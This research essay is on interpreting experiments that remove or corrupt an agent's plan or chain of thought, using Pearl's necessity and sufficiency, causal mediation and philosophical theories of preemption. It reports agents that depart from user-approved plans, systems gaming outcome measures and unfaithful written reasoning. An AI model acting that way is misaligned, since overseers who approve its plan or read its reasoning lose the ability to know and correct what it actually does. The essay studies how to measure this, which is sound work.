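# Necessity, sufficiency and overdetermination: how to interpret tests that perturb a language model's plan

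## Plans, executors and the problem of a null result

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more of it. An agent is a language model inside software that lets it open files, run code, click through websites, read the results and act again. Many agents work from a plan, a written sequence of steps or subgoals supplied with the task. The executor is the model or agent that receives both and does the work. To find out whether an executor follows its plan, researchers change or remove the plan and check whether the result changes. Often it doesn't, because the executor could have done the task without the plan, which makes the experiment hard to interpret.

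The plan can come from a person, a second model or an earlier call to the executor. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) describes a system for web tasks with a separate planner. When the request is to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor turns these steps into clicks and keystrokes. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) specifies the executor's input at each call: the goal, the current observation, the complete plan, the history so far and a grammar of permitted actions. A small model, Qwen3-8B, produces one action from this input, and the loop runs until the task succeeds, something fails or a budget runs out.

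The executor in *Plan-and-Patch* takes the planned actions strictly in order. Coding agents usually have more latitude. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) calls their plans advisory because nothing in the software enforces them. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the executor has the plan in its context but still chooses one action at a time. The paper adds that success does not show whether the agent followed a deliberate plan or succeeded through memorisation or luck.

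This matters most to someone who has approved the plan. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* teaches software engineers to start in a mode where the model can read the code but not change it. The model writes a plan, and the engineer corrects it before coding starts. Without that stage, the reviewer sees nothing until the change is finished, when rework is slow. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) draws the same contrast for an AI that advises on business decisions. Developers can train it on returns, which reward what looks good in hindsight, or on actions that a human supervisor judges good in foresight. Ought prefers to supervise the process partly because some tasks, such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, have no outcome to check, and partly because systems can learn to game outcome measures. Both approaches assume that the approved steps are the ones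 that produce the result.

Users complain that agents sometimes don't follow their plans. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted 6,623 failures that users had reported on Reddit and put 763 of them (11.5%) in a category for departures from the expected course of execution, such as an approved plan. The paper paraphrases one user's account as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." These counts of complaints don't measure how often agents depart from plans. In a companion study, 73 experienced users thought the kinds of failure they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice.

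### Compliance, dependence and following

"Following a plan" can mean three different things, and much of the confusion over null results comes from treating them as the same.

Compliance is a match between the steps an agent takes and the steps in its plan, whatever caused the match. An evaluator can score it from the record of a single run. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a measure called plan adherence, for which a language model checks whether the actions correspond to each planned step. The paper distinguishes plan adherence from plan quality, since an agent can closely follow a plan that does not solve the user's problem. A high adherence score does not show that the plan caused the actions. If the plan is to find the fault, fix it and run the tests, a competent coding agent might have done those things in that order without a plan.

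An outcome depends on a plan if it would have been different had the plan been different. Researchers who study the reasoning that models write out before answering often base their definitions on this kind of dependence. *LIFT* (2025) calls a reasoning trace faithful if the answer causally depends on the steps, and measures this by altering a step and recording how far the probability of the original answer falls. An agent can depend on a plan that it follows only loosely. One of the coding agents that Liu and colleagues tested complied with its plan less than the others did, but its performance still fell sharply when the plan was removed.

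As a working definition, an executor follows a plan when the plan's content produces the steps the executor takes. The overseer cares about following, and neither a match between the steps and the plan nor the outcome's dependence on the plan settles whether it occurred. Suppose a driver takes every turn her navigation device announces, on a route she knows by heart. Her turns match the instructions, but she would still get home with the device off, so her arrival doesn't depend on it. Neither fact shows whether she took her turns from the device or from memory while it was on.

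### Four executors and a hundred tasks

A perturbation is a deliberate change to the plan with the rest of the input held fixed. The researcher can remove the plan, corrupt it by putting an error in a step, or replace it with another plan. The researcher runs the executor on a set of tasks with the original plans, runs it again with the perturbed ones, and compares the outcomes. Each task should preferably be run several times, because a model can behave differently each time it runs on the same input. If the measured outcome does not detectably change, the test has given a null result.

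Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with a valid plan, meaning one that reaches the goal if the executor carries it out. An executor's unaided success rate, *a*, is the share of tasks it solves with no plan. Take three executors that can solve the same 90 tasks unaided, so that *a* = 0.9 for each, and assume that chance doesn't affect their results. The first ignores the plan and works out its own solution. The second follows the plan and uses its own solution as a backup if the plan is missing or fails. The third carries out the plan and its own solution in parallel, and succeeds if either works. A fourth executor follows the plan and has no backup. It never attempts its own solution to any task, so its *a* is 0, even if its underlying model could solve some of them in another set-up.

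| Executor | Successes with the plan | Successes after removal | On the 90 easy tasks (with / after) | On the 10 hard tasks (with / after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the plan | 90 | 90 | 90 / 90 | 0 / 0 |
| Follows it, with a backup | 100 | 90 | 90 / 90 | 10 / 0 |
| Runs plan and own solution in parallel | 100 | 90 | 90 / 90 | 10 / 0 |
| Follows it, no backup | 100 | 0 | 90 / 0 | 10 / 0 |

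The first three executors succeed on all 90 easy tasks with or without the plan, so these tasks can't distinguish them. A benchmark made up of such tasks would give the same null result for an executor that never used the plan and for one that took every step from it.

The ten hard tasks do separate the executor that ignores its plan from the rest, but they are a thin basis. When every plan is valid, the follower with a backup loses 1 − *a* of the tasks on removal, which here is ten in a hundred and at *a* = 0.99 would be one. A researcher who drew 20 of the 100 tasks at random would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of drawing no hard task at all. And even the full hundred leave the second and third executors with identical scores in every column, although one holds its own solution in reserve and the other is using it all along. (Philosophers of causation call the first arrangement preemption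 and the second overdetermination.)

*BEAGLE* (2026), a system built to emulate human learners, has an executor that resembles the fourth executor. It splits its agent into a strategist and an executor, and the executor implements the strategist's directive without diagnosing the problem. According to the paper, the executor follows flawed directives even with full access to the code and error messages, which is what the designers want from a simulated learner. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for planner–executor systems, provides similar but less clear evidence. With Gemini-2.0-flash as the planner, success stayed at about 30% even when the newer Gemini-2.5-flash was the executor, and *PEAR* concludes that a stronger executor cannot offset a weak planner. But a bad plan can make an executor fail at a task it would have managed without a plan, so those figures do not show what the executors could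 do alone.

### What could lie behind a null result

An unchanged answer does not prove that a model ignored its plan. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tests written reasoning by replacing a step with one that contradicts it, letting the model continue from there, and having a second model judge how similar the new answer is to the old. Khanzadeh takes an unchanged answer as proof that the reasoning was theatre, with no effect on the answer. In one case, the model had to start from a denial of human-caused climate change and still reached practically its original answer. But Khanzadeh also reports that the model often notices the contradiction in its next steps and returns to the answer it would have given anyway. A model that corrects a false step is hardly ignoring the text. This gap in the inference matters more than the audit's numbers, which come from only thirty traces.

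Applied to plans, at least six explanations fit an unchanged outcome:

- The executor ignored the plan.
- A backup route took over. The executor was following the plan, met the gap or the error, and solved the task itself. *RFEval* (2026), which plants flaws in models' reasoning, separates responses that openly correct the flaw from those that correct it silently, and counts only the open corrections as faithful. A tally of right answers would lump them together.
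- Both routes ran, and either would have been enough. Researchers who disable parts of neural networks meet the same difficulty: as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes, removing a component can leave behaviour unchanged because redundant pathways compensate.
- The plan says what the executor would do anyway. Removing it takes away a text whose content the executor already had from training.
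- The perturbation was too weak. A reworded step may carry the same instruction, and Khanzadeh's test sets a minimum strength for this reason. Removal can also be incomplete. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) points out that thoughts an agent wrote with the plan in view can carry plan-derived text into the later history, where it survives the deletion of the plan.
- The outcome measure was too coarse. A pass-or-fail score misses an executor that took a different route to the same end, or that needed three times as many steps. The probability measure in *LIFT* would pick up some changes that a count of right answers cannot.

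Several of these can hold at once, and different ones can hold on different tasks in the same test.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tries to rule out redundancy with a calculation. It finds that GPT-5.4 has a necessity of 0.1% when classifying sentences as positive or negative in tone, where necessity is roughly the share of reasoning steps whose removal changes the answer. The paper argues that if redundancy explained this figure, the model would need at least 1,000 independent routes to a simple verdict, which is absurd. This calculation assumes that necessity is one divided by the number of routes. But a single backup that never fails reduces necessity to zero, and the follower with a backup has zero necessity on the easy tasks with only two routes to the answer. GPT-5.4 may well ignore its written reasoning on such an easy task, but the calculation doesn't establish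 that. The paper acknowledges that its estimate is biased if the model recognises an incomplete trace and compensates.

### The causal graph

We can draw the difficulty as a diagram of the task *T*, the plan *P* and the outcome *Y*. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second while everything else stays fixed.

- *T* → *P*: the planner writes the plan for the task.
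- *P* → *Y*: the plan affects the outcome through the steps the executor takes from it.
- *T* → *Y*: the task affects the outcome by every route that does not pass through the plan, above all the executor's own solution.

Causal mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for graphs of this shape, divides the total effect of *T* on *Y* into an indirect effect through *P* and a direct effect that bypasses *P*. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) applies it to components inside a model. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes a network designed so that its input reaches the output only through a layer of concepts, which makes the direct effect zero. The follower with no backup has the same structure, with the plan in place of the concepts.

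An intervention sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Setting the plan to some other plan *p′* is written do(*P* = *p′*), and it cuts the arrow from *T* to *P*, so the task no longer affects which plan is used. Merely comparing runs that had good plans with runs that had bad ones could mix the plan's influence with the task's, since easy tasks may lead to better plans. But the intervention leaves *T* → *Y* untouched, and a backup route runs along that arrow.

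A clean intervention also changes nothing except the plan's content, but deleting the plan changes other things too. *Plans Fade Fast*, which compares a model's internal states with and without a plan in the history, warns that the two conditions also differ in length, in the position of every later word and in the structure of the conversation. To isolate the effect of content, it calls for more controls, such as filler text of the same length, a plan with its parts shuffled and a paraphrase. If the model does as well with filler as with the plan, the plan's content was not what helped.

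Some measures fix the interpretation of a null result by definition. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) scores how far the written reasoning mediates an answer by comparing the drop after an intervention on the reasoning with the drop after a control intervention, and it calls one minus this score "bypass". To keep out noise, it sets the score to 0 when both drops are tiny, which makes bypass 1. A model with a perfect backup shows no drop, so it is scored as bypassing its reasoning completely. The paper's explanation is more careful than the label "bypass" and says that a low score indicates weak coupling to the text "under these interventions".

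We can write the four executors as functions on the graph. Let *v* be 1 if the executor has a valid plan and 0 if not, and let *s* be 1 if its own solution would work and 0 if not. The executor that ignores the plan has *Y* = *s*, and the follower with no backup has *Y* = *v*. The follower with a backup has *Y* = max(*v*, *s*), since it succeeds if either the plan or its own solution works. On an easy task *s* = 1, so its *Y* is 1 whatever the value of *v*, and perturbing the plan gives a null result.

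The parallel executor also has *Y* = max(*v*, *s*). In this simple model, no setting of *P* distinguishes it from the follower with a backup if *Y* records only success or failure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of this problem, a network that copies its input to two internal nodes and turns its output on if either node is on. The inputs and outputs alone are consistent with explanations that use the first node, the second, or both, and the paper recommends reporting that all three fit. Forcing each node on separately while the input is off shows that both have a working path to the output. In an executor, the counterparts of those nodes are in the steps between the plan and the outcome, which a count of successes leaves out.

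## Necessity and sufficiency, and how to measure them

Lawyers settle most disputes about causation with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Removing a plan and running the executor again applies this test to the plan. The test breaks down when the outcome could have come about in more than one way. If two factories each release enough waste to kill the fish in a river, the fish would still have died if only one had done so, and neither factory counts as a cause under the test. The same problem arises when an executor has both a good plan and a good solution of its own.

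### Part of a sufficient set

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a looser condition in "Causes and Conditions" (1965). His example is a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't sufficient on its own, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient, but the others would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. The set as a whole wasn't necessary, since a fire can start in other ways. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

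A valid plan can be an INUS condition. It is not enough for success by itself, but it is enough when combined with working tools and an executor that acts on it. If the executor could also have solved the task without the plan, the set of conditions that contains the plan is unnecessary, so the plan fails the but-for test but is still an INUS condition. For such a condition to be the cause on a particular occasion, Mackie also required that the rest of its set be present and that no other sufficient set be present. The parallel executor does not meet the last requirement on an easy task, because two sufficient sets are present at once, so the problem of overdetermination returns.

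Legal scholars dropped the requirement. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had developed a similar idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Richard Wright turned it into the NESS test in 1985. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. Both of the parallel executor's routes therefore count as causes of its success. For the executor that ignores its plan, the plan is not a cause, because any sufficient set that includes the plan is still sufficient without it.

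So the NESS test gives different verdicts on two executors that a removal experiment can't tell apart on easy tasks. The trouble is that a researcher has to know which sets were sufficient before applying it, and this is what the experiment was supposed to reveal. (Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's later definition of an actual cause also starts from a known causal model.)

### Pearl's three probabilities

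The tests above give a yes or no answer about a single event. In 1999, Pearl defined probabilistic versions that suit experiments with many runs. For each task, let *Y*₁ be the outcome the executor would have with the plan and *Y*₀ the outcome it would have without it, where 1 means success and 0 means failure. "Pr" stands for probability because *P* already stands for the plan.

- The probability of necessity, PN = Pr(*Y*₀ = 0 | plan, *Y* = 1), is the chance that a run which had the plan and succeeded would have failed without it.
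- The probability of sufficiency, PS = Pr(*Y*₁ = 1 | no plan, *Y* = 0), is the chance that a run which lacked the plan and failed would have succeeded with it.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS = Pr(*Y*₁ = 1 and *Y*₀ = 0), is the share of all tasks on which the plan makes the difference between failure and success.

For the four executors and their hundred tasks, the values are:

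| Executor | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it, with a backup | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Runs plan and own solution in parallel | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Follows it, no backup | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The follower with a backup succeeds on all 100 tasks with the plan and would fail on ten of them without it, so its PN is 10/100. Adding the plan would turn all ten of those failures into successes, so its PS is 10/10.

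PS distinguishes this executor from the one that ignores its plan much more clearly than PN does. When every plan works, a follower with a backup has a PN of 1 − *a*, the share of tasks it fails when the plan is removed. This PN falls as the underlying model gets better at the tasks, even if the executor uses its plan exactly as before. PS stays at 1, but the researcher has fewer failures from which to estimate it.

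On the 90 easy tasks alone, PS is undefined for the first three executors, and adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't change that. These executors never fail without the plan, so there are no failures for the plan to correct.

Even a PS of 1 doesn't show that an executor follows its plan in general. An executor could try its own solution first and open the plan only when it gets stuck. It would solve the 90 easy tasks by itself and use the plan on the ten hard ones. Its PN would be 0.10 and its PS 1, the same as for the follower with a backup, even though it used the plan on only a tenth of the tasks.

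### What two success rates can establish

The table uses both outcomes for every task, but a single run shows only one of them. In 2000, Jin Tian and Pearl worked out how far the success rates alone can pin the three probabilities down. Let *w* be the success rate with the plan and *a*, as before, the rate without it. If the researcher decides which runs get the plan, so that easy tasks don't attract better plans, then

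max(0, *w* − *a*) ≤ PNS ≤ min(*w*, 1 − *a*).

The lower bound holds because at most a share *a* of the tasks can succeed without the plan, so at least *w* − *a* succeed only with it. The upper bound holds because the plan makes the difference only on tasks that succeed with it and fail without it. Dividing both bounds by *w* gives the bounds on PN, and dividing them by 1 − *a* gives those on PS.

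These bounds can be wide. For the executor that ignores its plan, *w* and *a* are both 0.9, so its PNS could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, its PN from 0 to 0.11, and its PS from 0 to 1. An executor would have the same two success rates if the plan made it succeed at ten tasks it would otherwise have failed, but fail at ten others it would otherwise have completed. So the plan may have changed some outcomes even when the success rate is unchanged.

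An assumption called monotonicity removes this uncertainty. It states that the plan never turns a success into a failure. The lower bounds then become exact:

- PN = (*w* − *a*) / *w*
- PS = (*w* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)
- PNS = *w* − *a*

The assumption holds in the example, where every plan is valid. It is much less safe for plans that a model wrote, since a bad plan can make the executor fail a task it would have completed without one. If *w* = 1, the two bounds on PNS meet at 1 − *a*, so the assumption isn't needed.

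Unlike researchers who test drugs, those who test language models can also run the same task both ways. If the executor always behaves identically on identical input, comparing each task's two runs reveals *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ directly, including any tasks that the plan ruined. If the model's output varies, a single pair of runs can't reveal them, but repeated runs can estimate *w* and *a* for each task. Averaging the resulting bounds over tasks generally gives a narrower range than calculating them from the overall success rates.

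### Two definitions from work on written reasoning

Much of the work on measuring these quantities in language models concerns chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Unlike a supplied plan, a chain of thought is written by the model from the question, so the model may be able to recover much of what a researcher deletes.

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Pearl's definitions to shorten chains of thought. Its probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that inserting a chain would turn a wrong answer into the right one. Its probability of necessity (PN) applies to a single step, and is the probability that a right answer would become wrong if that step were replaced with a wrong one and a model wrote the rest of the chain afresh.

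The procedure simplifies both. A chain's PS is 1 if it leads to the right answer and 0 otherwise. For each step of a successful chain, a model then writes a replacement with a different meaning and continues from there, repeating this several times. A validating model grades the results for coherence, logic and the final answer. The step's score is one minus the average grade, and the procedure discards steps that score below a threshold.

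The simplified PS drops the condition that the answer would otherwise have been wrong. Yu and colleagues prove that a chain which always yields the right answer has a PS of 1, but their proof assumes that some alternative chain could fail. When the model gets a question right whatever chain it writes, that assumption is false and Pearl's PS is undefined, yet the procedure records 1. If the simplified PS were applied to plans, the executor that ignores its plan would score 1 on all 90 easy tasks.

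Their necessity score has a different limitation, which is that it doesn't show whether the model was using a step before it was replaced. The model writes a new continuation after each replacement, so it can find another way to the answer, and the original step then scores as unnecessary. That is reasonable if the goal is to cut surplus text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, one version of the method cut the average chain from 8.1 steps to 2.0 while accuracy rose from 90.0% to 97.0%.

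On AIME, a much harder maths competition, the same version cut the average only from 12.5 steps to 12.3. The procedure prunes only chains that reach the right answer, and just 16.7% of chains did so at the start, so the small drop doesn't show that hard problems need every step. With DeepSeek-R1, which started at 79.2% accuracy on AIME, the average fell from 157.8 steps to 68.3.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define sufficiency in terms of information. Write *Q* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer. They ask three things of a faithful chain:

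- Sufficiency: *H*(*A* | *C*) is low. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so a reader who sees the chain can nearly tell what the answer will be.
- Completeness: *I*(*Q*; *A* | *C*) is close to 0. *I* is mutual information, so once a reader has the chain, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer.
- Necessity: the answer depends causally on the chain, so changing the chain changes the answer.

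A chain can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others. Sufficiency in this sense is also quite different from Pearl's. Suppose an executor never reads its plan but happens to take the steps the plan lists. An outside reader could predict those steps from the plan, so the plan is sufficient as information, but its PS could be 0. Jia and colleagues make clear that low entropy shows that the relevant information is in the text, but not whether the model relied on it.

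One of their measures of necessity is a removal test. It compares the model's usual probabilities over possible answers with those it gives when the answer has no access to the chain. A larger gap between the two distributions means the chain is more necessary.

To check the measure, the team took hard science questions on which a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether the chain mentioned the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The removal measure should therefore have ranked Qwen higher, but it ranked DeepSeek higher.

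The paper attributes this to a bias in the measure, but a backup route could produce the same pattern. The hint is still in the prompt after the chain is removed, so the model can fall back on it to find the answer. Removing the chain could then have little effect even if the model had been using it. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

It prefers a measure that did rank the two models correctly. This measure calculates how strongly the answer responds to tiny changes in the internal representation of each word, and takes the chain's share of the total. But with only two models to rank, a measure that ranked at random would be right half the time.

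### Deleting one step, or showing only one

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* uses a simpler method that works on any model available through a paid API. It splits a chain of reasoning into sentences, ignores those shorter than 15 characters, and treats the rest as steps. For a chain of *n* steps, it runs *n* probes with one step deleted, *n* with only one step shown, and three with the steps in random order. Necessity is the share of steps whose deletion changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that recover the answer when shown alone.

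The study covers 16 models and up to six tasks, including sentiment (is a film review positive or negative?), grade-school maths and medical questions. These are some of the results:

| Model | Sentiment: necessity / sufficiency | Maths: necessity / sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% / 1.6% | 87.5% / 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% / 44.3% | 91.3% / 5.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% / 60.7% | 28.4% / 70.5% |
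| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% / 79.5% | 1.4% / 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% / 91.4% | 4.8% / 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% / 98.2% | 8.8% / 80.3% |

The paper multiplies necessity by one minus sufficiency, so a model scores well if each step matters and no step is enough alone. This is somewhat reasonable for single steps, but it would give misleading scores for whole plans. The follower with no backup, whose PN and PS are both 1, would score 1 × (1 − 1) = 0.

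The paper also compares accuracy with and without written reasoning and sorts the results into three modes. Reasoning is "genuine" if it adds more than 20 percentage points to accuracy and more than 20% of steps are necessary. It is "scaffolding" if it adds that much but few steps are necessary, and "decorative" if it meets neither condition. No model-task pair had necessary steps without a gain in accuracy.

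Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K is the most striking case of scaffolding. It scored 2% when it had to answer directly and 96% with reasoning, yet deleting a step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. The paper concludes that the reasoning helps through its structure rather than its content.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the two figures measure different things. Taken at face value, the accuracies put the PN of the whole chain at about 0.98, since (0.96 − 0.02) / 0.96 ≈ 0.98. The 1.4% is the necessity of one sentence when the model still has all the others. Suppose a solution contains "three boxes of 12 make 36" and then "36 minus 5 leaves 31". Deleting the first sentence loses nothing, because the second repeats its result. A model can therefore need a group of steps even if it can do without any one of them. The same is true of plans. An executor that reads "edit line 40 of the settings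 file" will open the file even if the step telling it to do so has been deleted.

The 94 points are doubtful. Kimi also scored 3% when it had to classify reviews directly, and 0% on both tasks when the researchers tried three versions of the prompt. Random guessing would get about half of the reviews right, so scores near zero suggest that the replies were missing or unreadable, rather than that the model couldn't judge a review. The researchers nevertheless took the repeated zeros as proof that output format wasn't the problem.

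### Is a step shown alone really alone?

A step counts as sufficient in this study if the model gives its original answer when it is given only that step. The published prompt for the sentiment task tells the model to use only the quoted step, but it also includes the full review. The prompts for the other tasks have the same structure. A model that can classify the review without any reasoning step will therefore produce its original answer with almost any step quoted, even an irrelevant one.

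The study lacks a control that uses the same prompt with no step in it. Suppose a model gets 95% of questions right from the question alone and 96% when it also sees one step. The study's method would give the step a sufficiency of about 96%. Pearl's PS, assuming monotonicity, would be (0.96 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0.20, meaning that the step corrects a fifth of the answers the model would get wrong without it. GPT-5.4's 98.2% on sentiment could correspond to a PS anywhere from 0 to 1.

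The results for o4-mini, which the paper presents as its clearest example of genuine reasoning, look odd for a similar reason. Given the review and one step, o4-mini recovered its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. If its other replies were readable, it must have reversed its verdict on nearly every review. Deleting any one step apparently reversed the verdict 88.3% of the time, and shuffling the steps did so 91% of the time. Blank or unreadable replies, counted as changed answers, would explain all three figures more easily.

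The paper reports one error of this kind. On a task that sorts news stories by topic, the first version of the answer-reading software misread verbose replies and gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73%. Correcting the software lowered the figure to 3.5%. A test that counts changed answers needs to record separately how often there was no usable answer.

### The redundancy bound

One perfect backup route is enough to bring necessity to zero, so GPT-5.4's low necessity doesn't imply that it has 1,000 routes, a number the paper calls absurd. The derivation also reverses an inequality. The paper argues that if a model has *k* routes, each sufficient, deleting a step disrupts at most 1/*k* of them, so necessity should be at most 1/*k*. That gives *k* ≤ 1/necessity, or at most 1,000 routes for GPT-5.4, but the paper concludes that there are at least 1,000.

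Necessity would be exactly 1/*k* if the model used one of its *k* routes at random for each answer and couldn't use the others as backups when that route broke.

More realistically, backups sometimes fail. If three independent backups each fail one time in ten, breaking the main route changes the answer 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, so four routes are enough to produce GPT-5.4's figure. A main route with a single backup that fails one time in a thousand would also produce it. Both arrangements are plausible for a question as simple as whether a review is positive.

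The paper's second argument against compensation is that shuffling the steps gives results consistent with deleting them. But a model that can answer from the review would be unaffected by either change, so the agreement isn't evidence against a backup. Zhao and colleagues' True-Thinking Score goes further by also measuring a step's effect while its surroundings are perturbed.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much necessity varies with the task. The researchers wrote artificial reviews, some with a single telling word and others with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting in a beautiful story. Deleting a step changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time on the first kind and 35% on the second. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 8% and 28%. The researchers infer that conflict makes these models actually reason. Step deletion can't distinguish this from another possible explanation,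 that conflict makes the models' backup less reliable because a fresh reading of a mixed review can produce either answer.

### Necessary compared with what?

A plan is necessary only relative to some alternative, and the choice of alternative can change the result. Yu and colleagues compare a step with a different step and a fresh continuation, while the deletion study compares it with a gap where the step was. Neither comparison is the only correct one.

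*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clean example in which only the contrast changes. The method trains an agent to choose the better of two actions, one from an expert and one that the untrained model proposed. The researchers tested it on 400 pairs from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, under three conditions. In the first, the model wrote a rationale and then chose. In the second, the researchers closed the reasoning section before the model could write anything, so it had to choose directly. In the third, they inserted a plausible but wrong rationale for the worse action, as if the model had written it, and let the model complete only the choice.

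| | Original Qwen3-8B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own rationale | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct with no rationale | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct with a contrary rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Chose the action that the contrary rationale favoured | 81.75% | 28.25% |

For the trained model, removing the rationale cost 5.75 points and contradicting it cost 35.75. The Tian–Pearl bounds turn these into two different necessities. Compared with no rationale, the PN of the model's own rationale lies between 0.07 and 0.22. Compared with a contrary one, it lies between 0.41 and 0.57. (These ranges ignore sampling error, which is appreciable with 400 pairs.)

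The difference is even clearer in the original model. Removing its rationale had no detectable effect, so PN could be anything from 0 to 1. Giving it a contrary rationale eliminated nearly all of its correct choices, so PN for that contrast is at least 0.95. A researcher who had only removed the rationale might have concluded that such text did not affect the model's choices, even though the model chose the action the text favoured four times out of five.

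Contradicting text is therefore better than removing it for detecting whether the text can influence a model at all, but a large effect does not prove that the model normally relies on the text. A contrary rationale introduces a new cause by pushing the model towards a particular wrong action. The original model may have been equally able to choose without its own rationale and still have followed someone else's. Some of the errors may not come from following the rationale, since the trained model made the correct choice in 50.75% of cases, the choice the rationale favoured in 28.25%, and neither in the remaining 21%.

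The simple functions for the four executors record only whether a plan is valid, so they treat a missing plan and a misleading one alike. A follower with a backup will usually detect that it has no plan, but a misleading plan triggers the backup only if the executor detects that something has gone wrong. An instruction to edit the wrong file, for example, may produce no error message. The same executor could then show a null result when the plan is missing and a large drop when it is misleading.

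Training can also make a null result more likely by making the agent better at resisting bad arguments. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the agent followed the contrary rationale in 81.75% of cases before training and 28.25% after. The trained agent would be less faithful by a measure that equates faithfulness with sensitivity to altered text, although resisting a bad argument is usually desirable.

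Success rates can't show that an executor depends completely on its plan if the test only swaps one valid plan for another. Suppose the researcher replaces each plan with one that reaches the goal by a different route. The follower with no backup would take entirely different steps and still succeed on all 100 tasks. Its PN is 1 compared with no plan but 0 compared with the second plan, and in the second comparison the only evidence that it followed its plan is in the steps it took.

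## Overdetermination and preemption

In *Causation* (1973), the philosopher David Lewis objected to theories like Mackie's, which define a cause as part of a sufficient set of conditions. He argued that they tend to confuse a real cause with a preempted one, which would have produced the effect if the real cause had been absent. He proposed starting instead from what would have happened without the cause.

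### Chains of dependence

In Lewis's analysis, an event *e* causally depends on an event *c* if *e* would have occurred had *c* occurred, and would not have occurred had *c* not occurred. When both events did occur, the first condition holds automatically, so only the second, the but-for test, remains. To decide what would have happened without *c*, Lewis considers the possible worlds (complete ways things could have gone) that lack *c* and are otherwise most like ours. These worlds normally share our history until just before *c* and then depart from it in some small way. An experimenter who deletes a plan tries to create a situation of this kind.

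Lewis held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. He defined a causal chain as a series of events in which each depends on the one before, and he counted *c* as a cause of *e* if a chain leads from *c* to *e*, even if *e* does not depend on *c*.

Chains of dependence deal with early preemption, in which something stops the alternative process before the main one has finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes two assassins taking aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second doesn't fire because he sees her pull the trigger. The dictator would have died even without the first assassin, so his death doesn't depend on her taking aim. But the bullet in mid-air depends on her aim, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already decided not to fire. No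 such chain leads from the second assassin to the death.

To work out what would have happened if the bullet had not been in the air, Lewis says we should imagine that the first assassin fired as before and the bullet somehow failed to appear. He rejects the backward reasoning that without the bullet, she could not have fired, and so the second assassin would have.

The follower with a backup fits this pattern if it commits to the plan early. Suppose the executor has to make a failing software test pass. The plan is to edit a settings file, but on its own the executor would rewrite a function. The executor checks that the plan looks sound, drops its own idea and makes the edit. The edit depends on the plan. The test's passing depends on the edit, because the executor has dropped its own idea and the test would still have failed if the edit had not been saved. The plan is therefore a cause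 of the success by Lewis's definition, even though the executor would have succeeded without it.

Many agents don't commit themselves in this way. If the executor reruns the test after each edit and switches to its own solution whenever the test fails, the success no longer depends on the edit. If the edit had been missing, the test would have failed and the executor would have rewritten the function. This breaks the chain of dependence, even though the executor took every step from the plan.

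Lewis deliberately left out symmetric overdetermination, in which two causes both operate and neither has a better claim to be the cause. Schaffer (2003) gives the standard example of two rocks that shatter a window together, with neither arriving first or knocking the other off course. The parallel executor is also an example if both of its routes run to the end. Similarly, a coding agent might make the planned edit to the settings file and also rewrite the function, when either change alone would have made the test pass. Lewis called such cases useless for testing a theory because, he wrote, "I lack firm naive opinions about them."

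### A backup that stays ready to the end

Chains of dependence fail to identify the cause in cases of late preemption, where only the effect stops the alternative process. In an example by the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle had been. Suzy's throw is clearly the cause. But Billy's rock is on its way at every moment before the impact, so the shattering doesn't depend on any stage of her rock's flight.

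A coding agent would match this example if it worked in two copies of the software, following the plan in one and its own solution in the other, and submitted whichever passed the test first. If the planned version passes a minute earlier, the other version corresponds to Billy. The follower that retests after every edit raises the same difficulty, because only success prevents it from using its backup.

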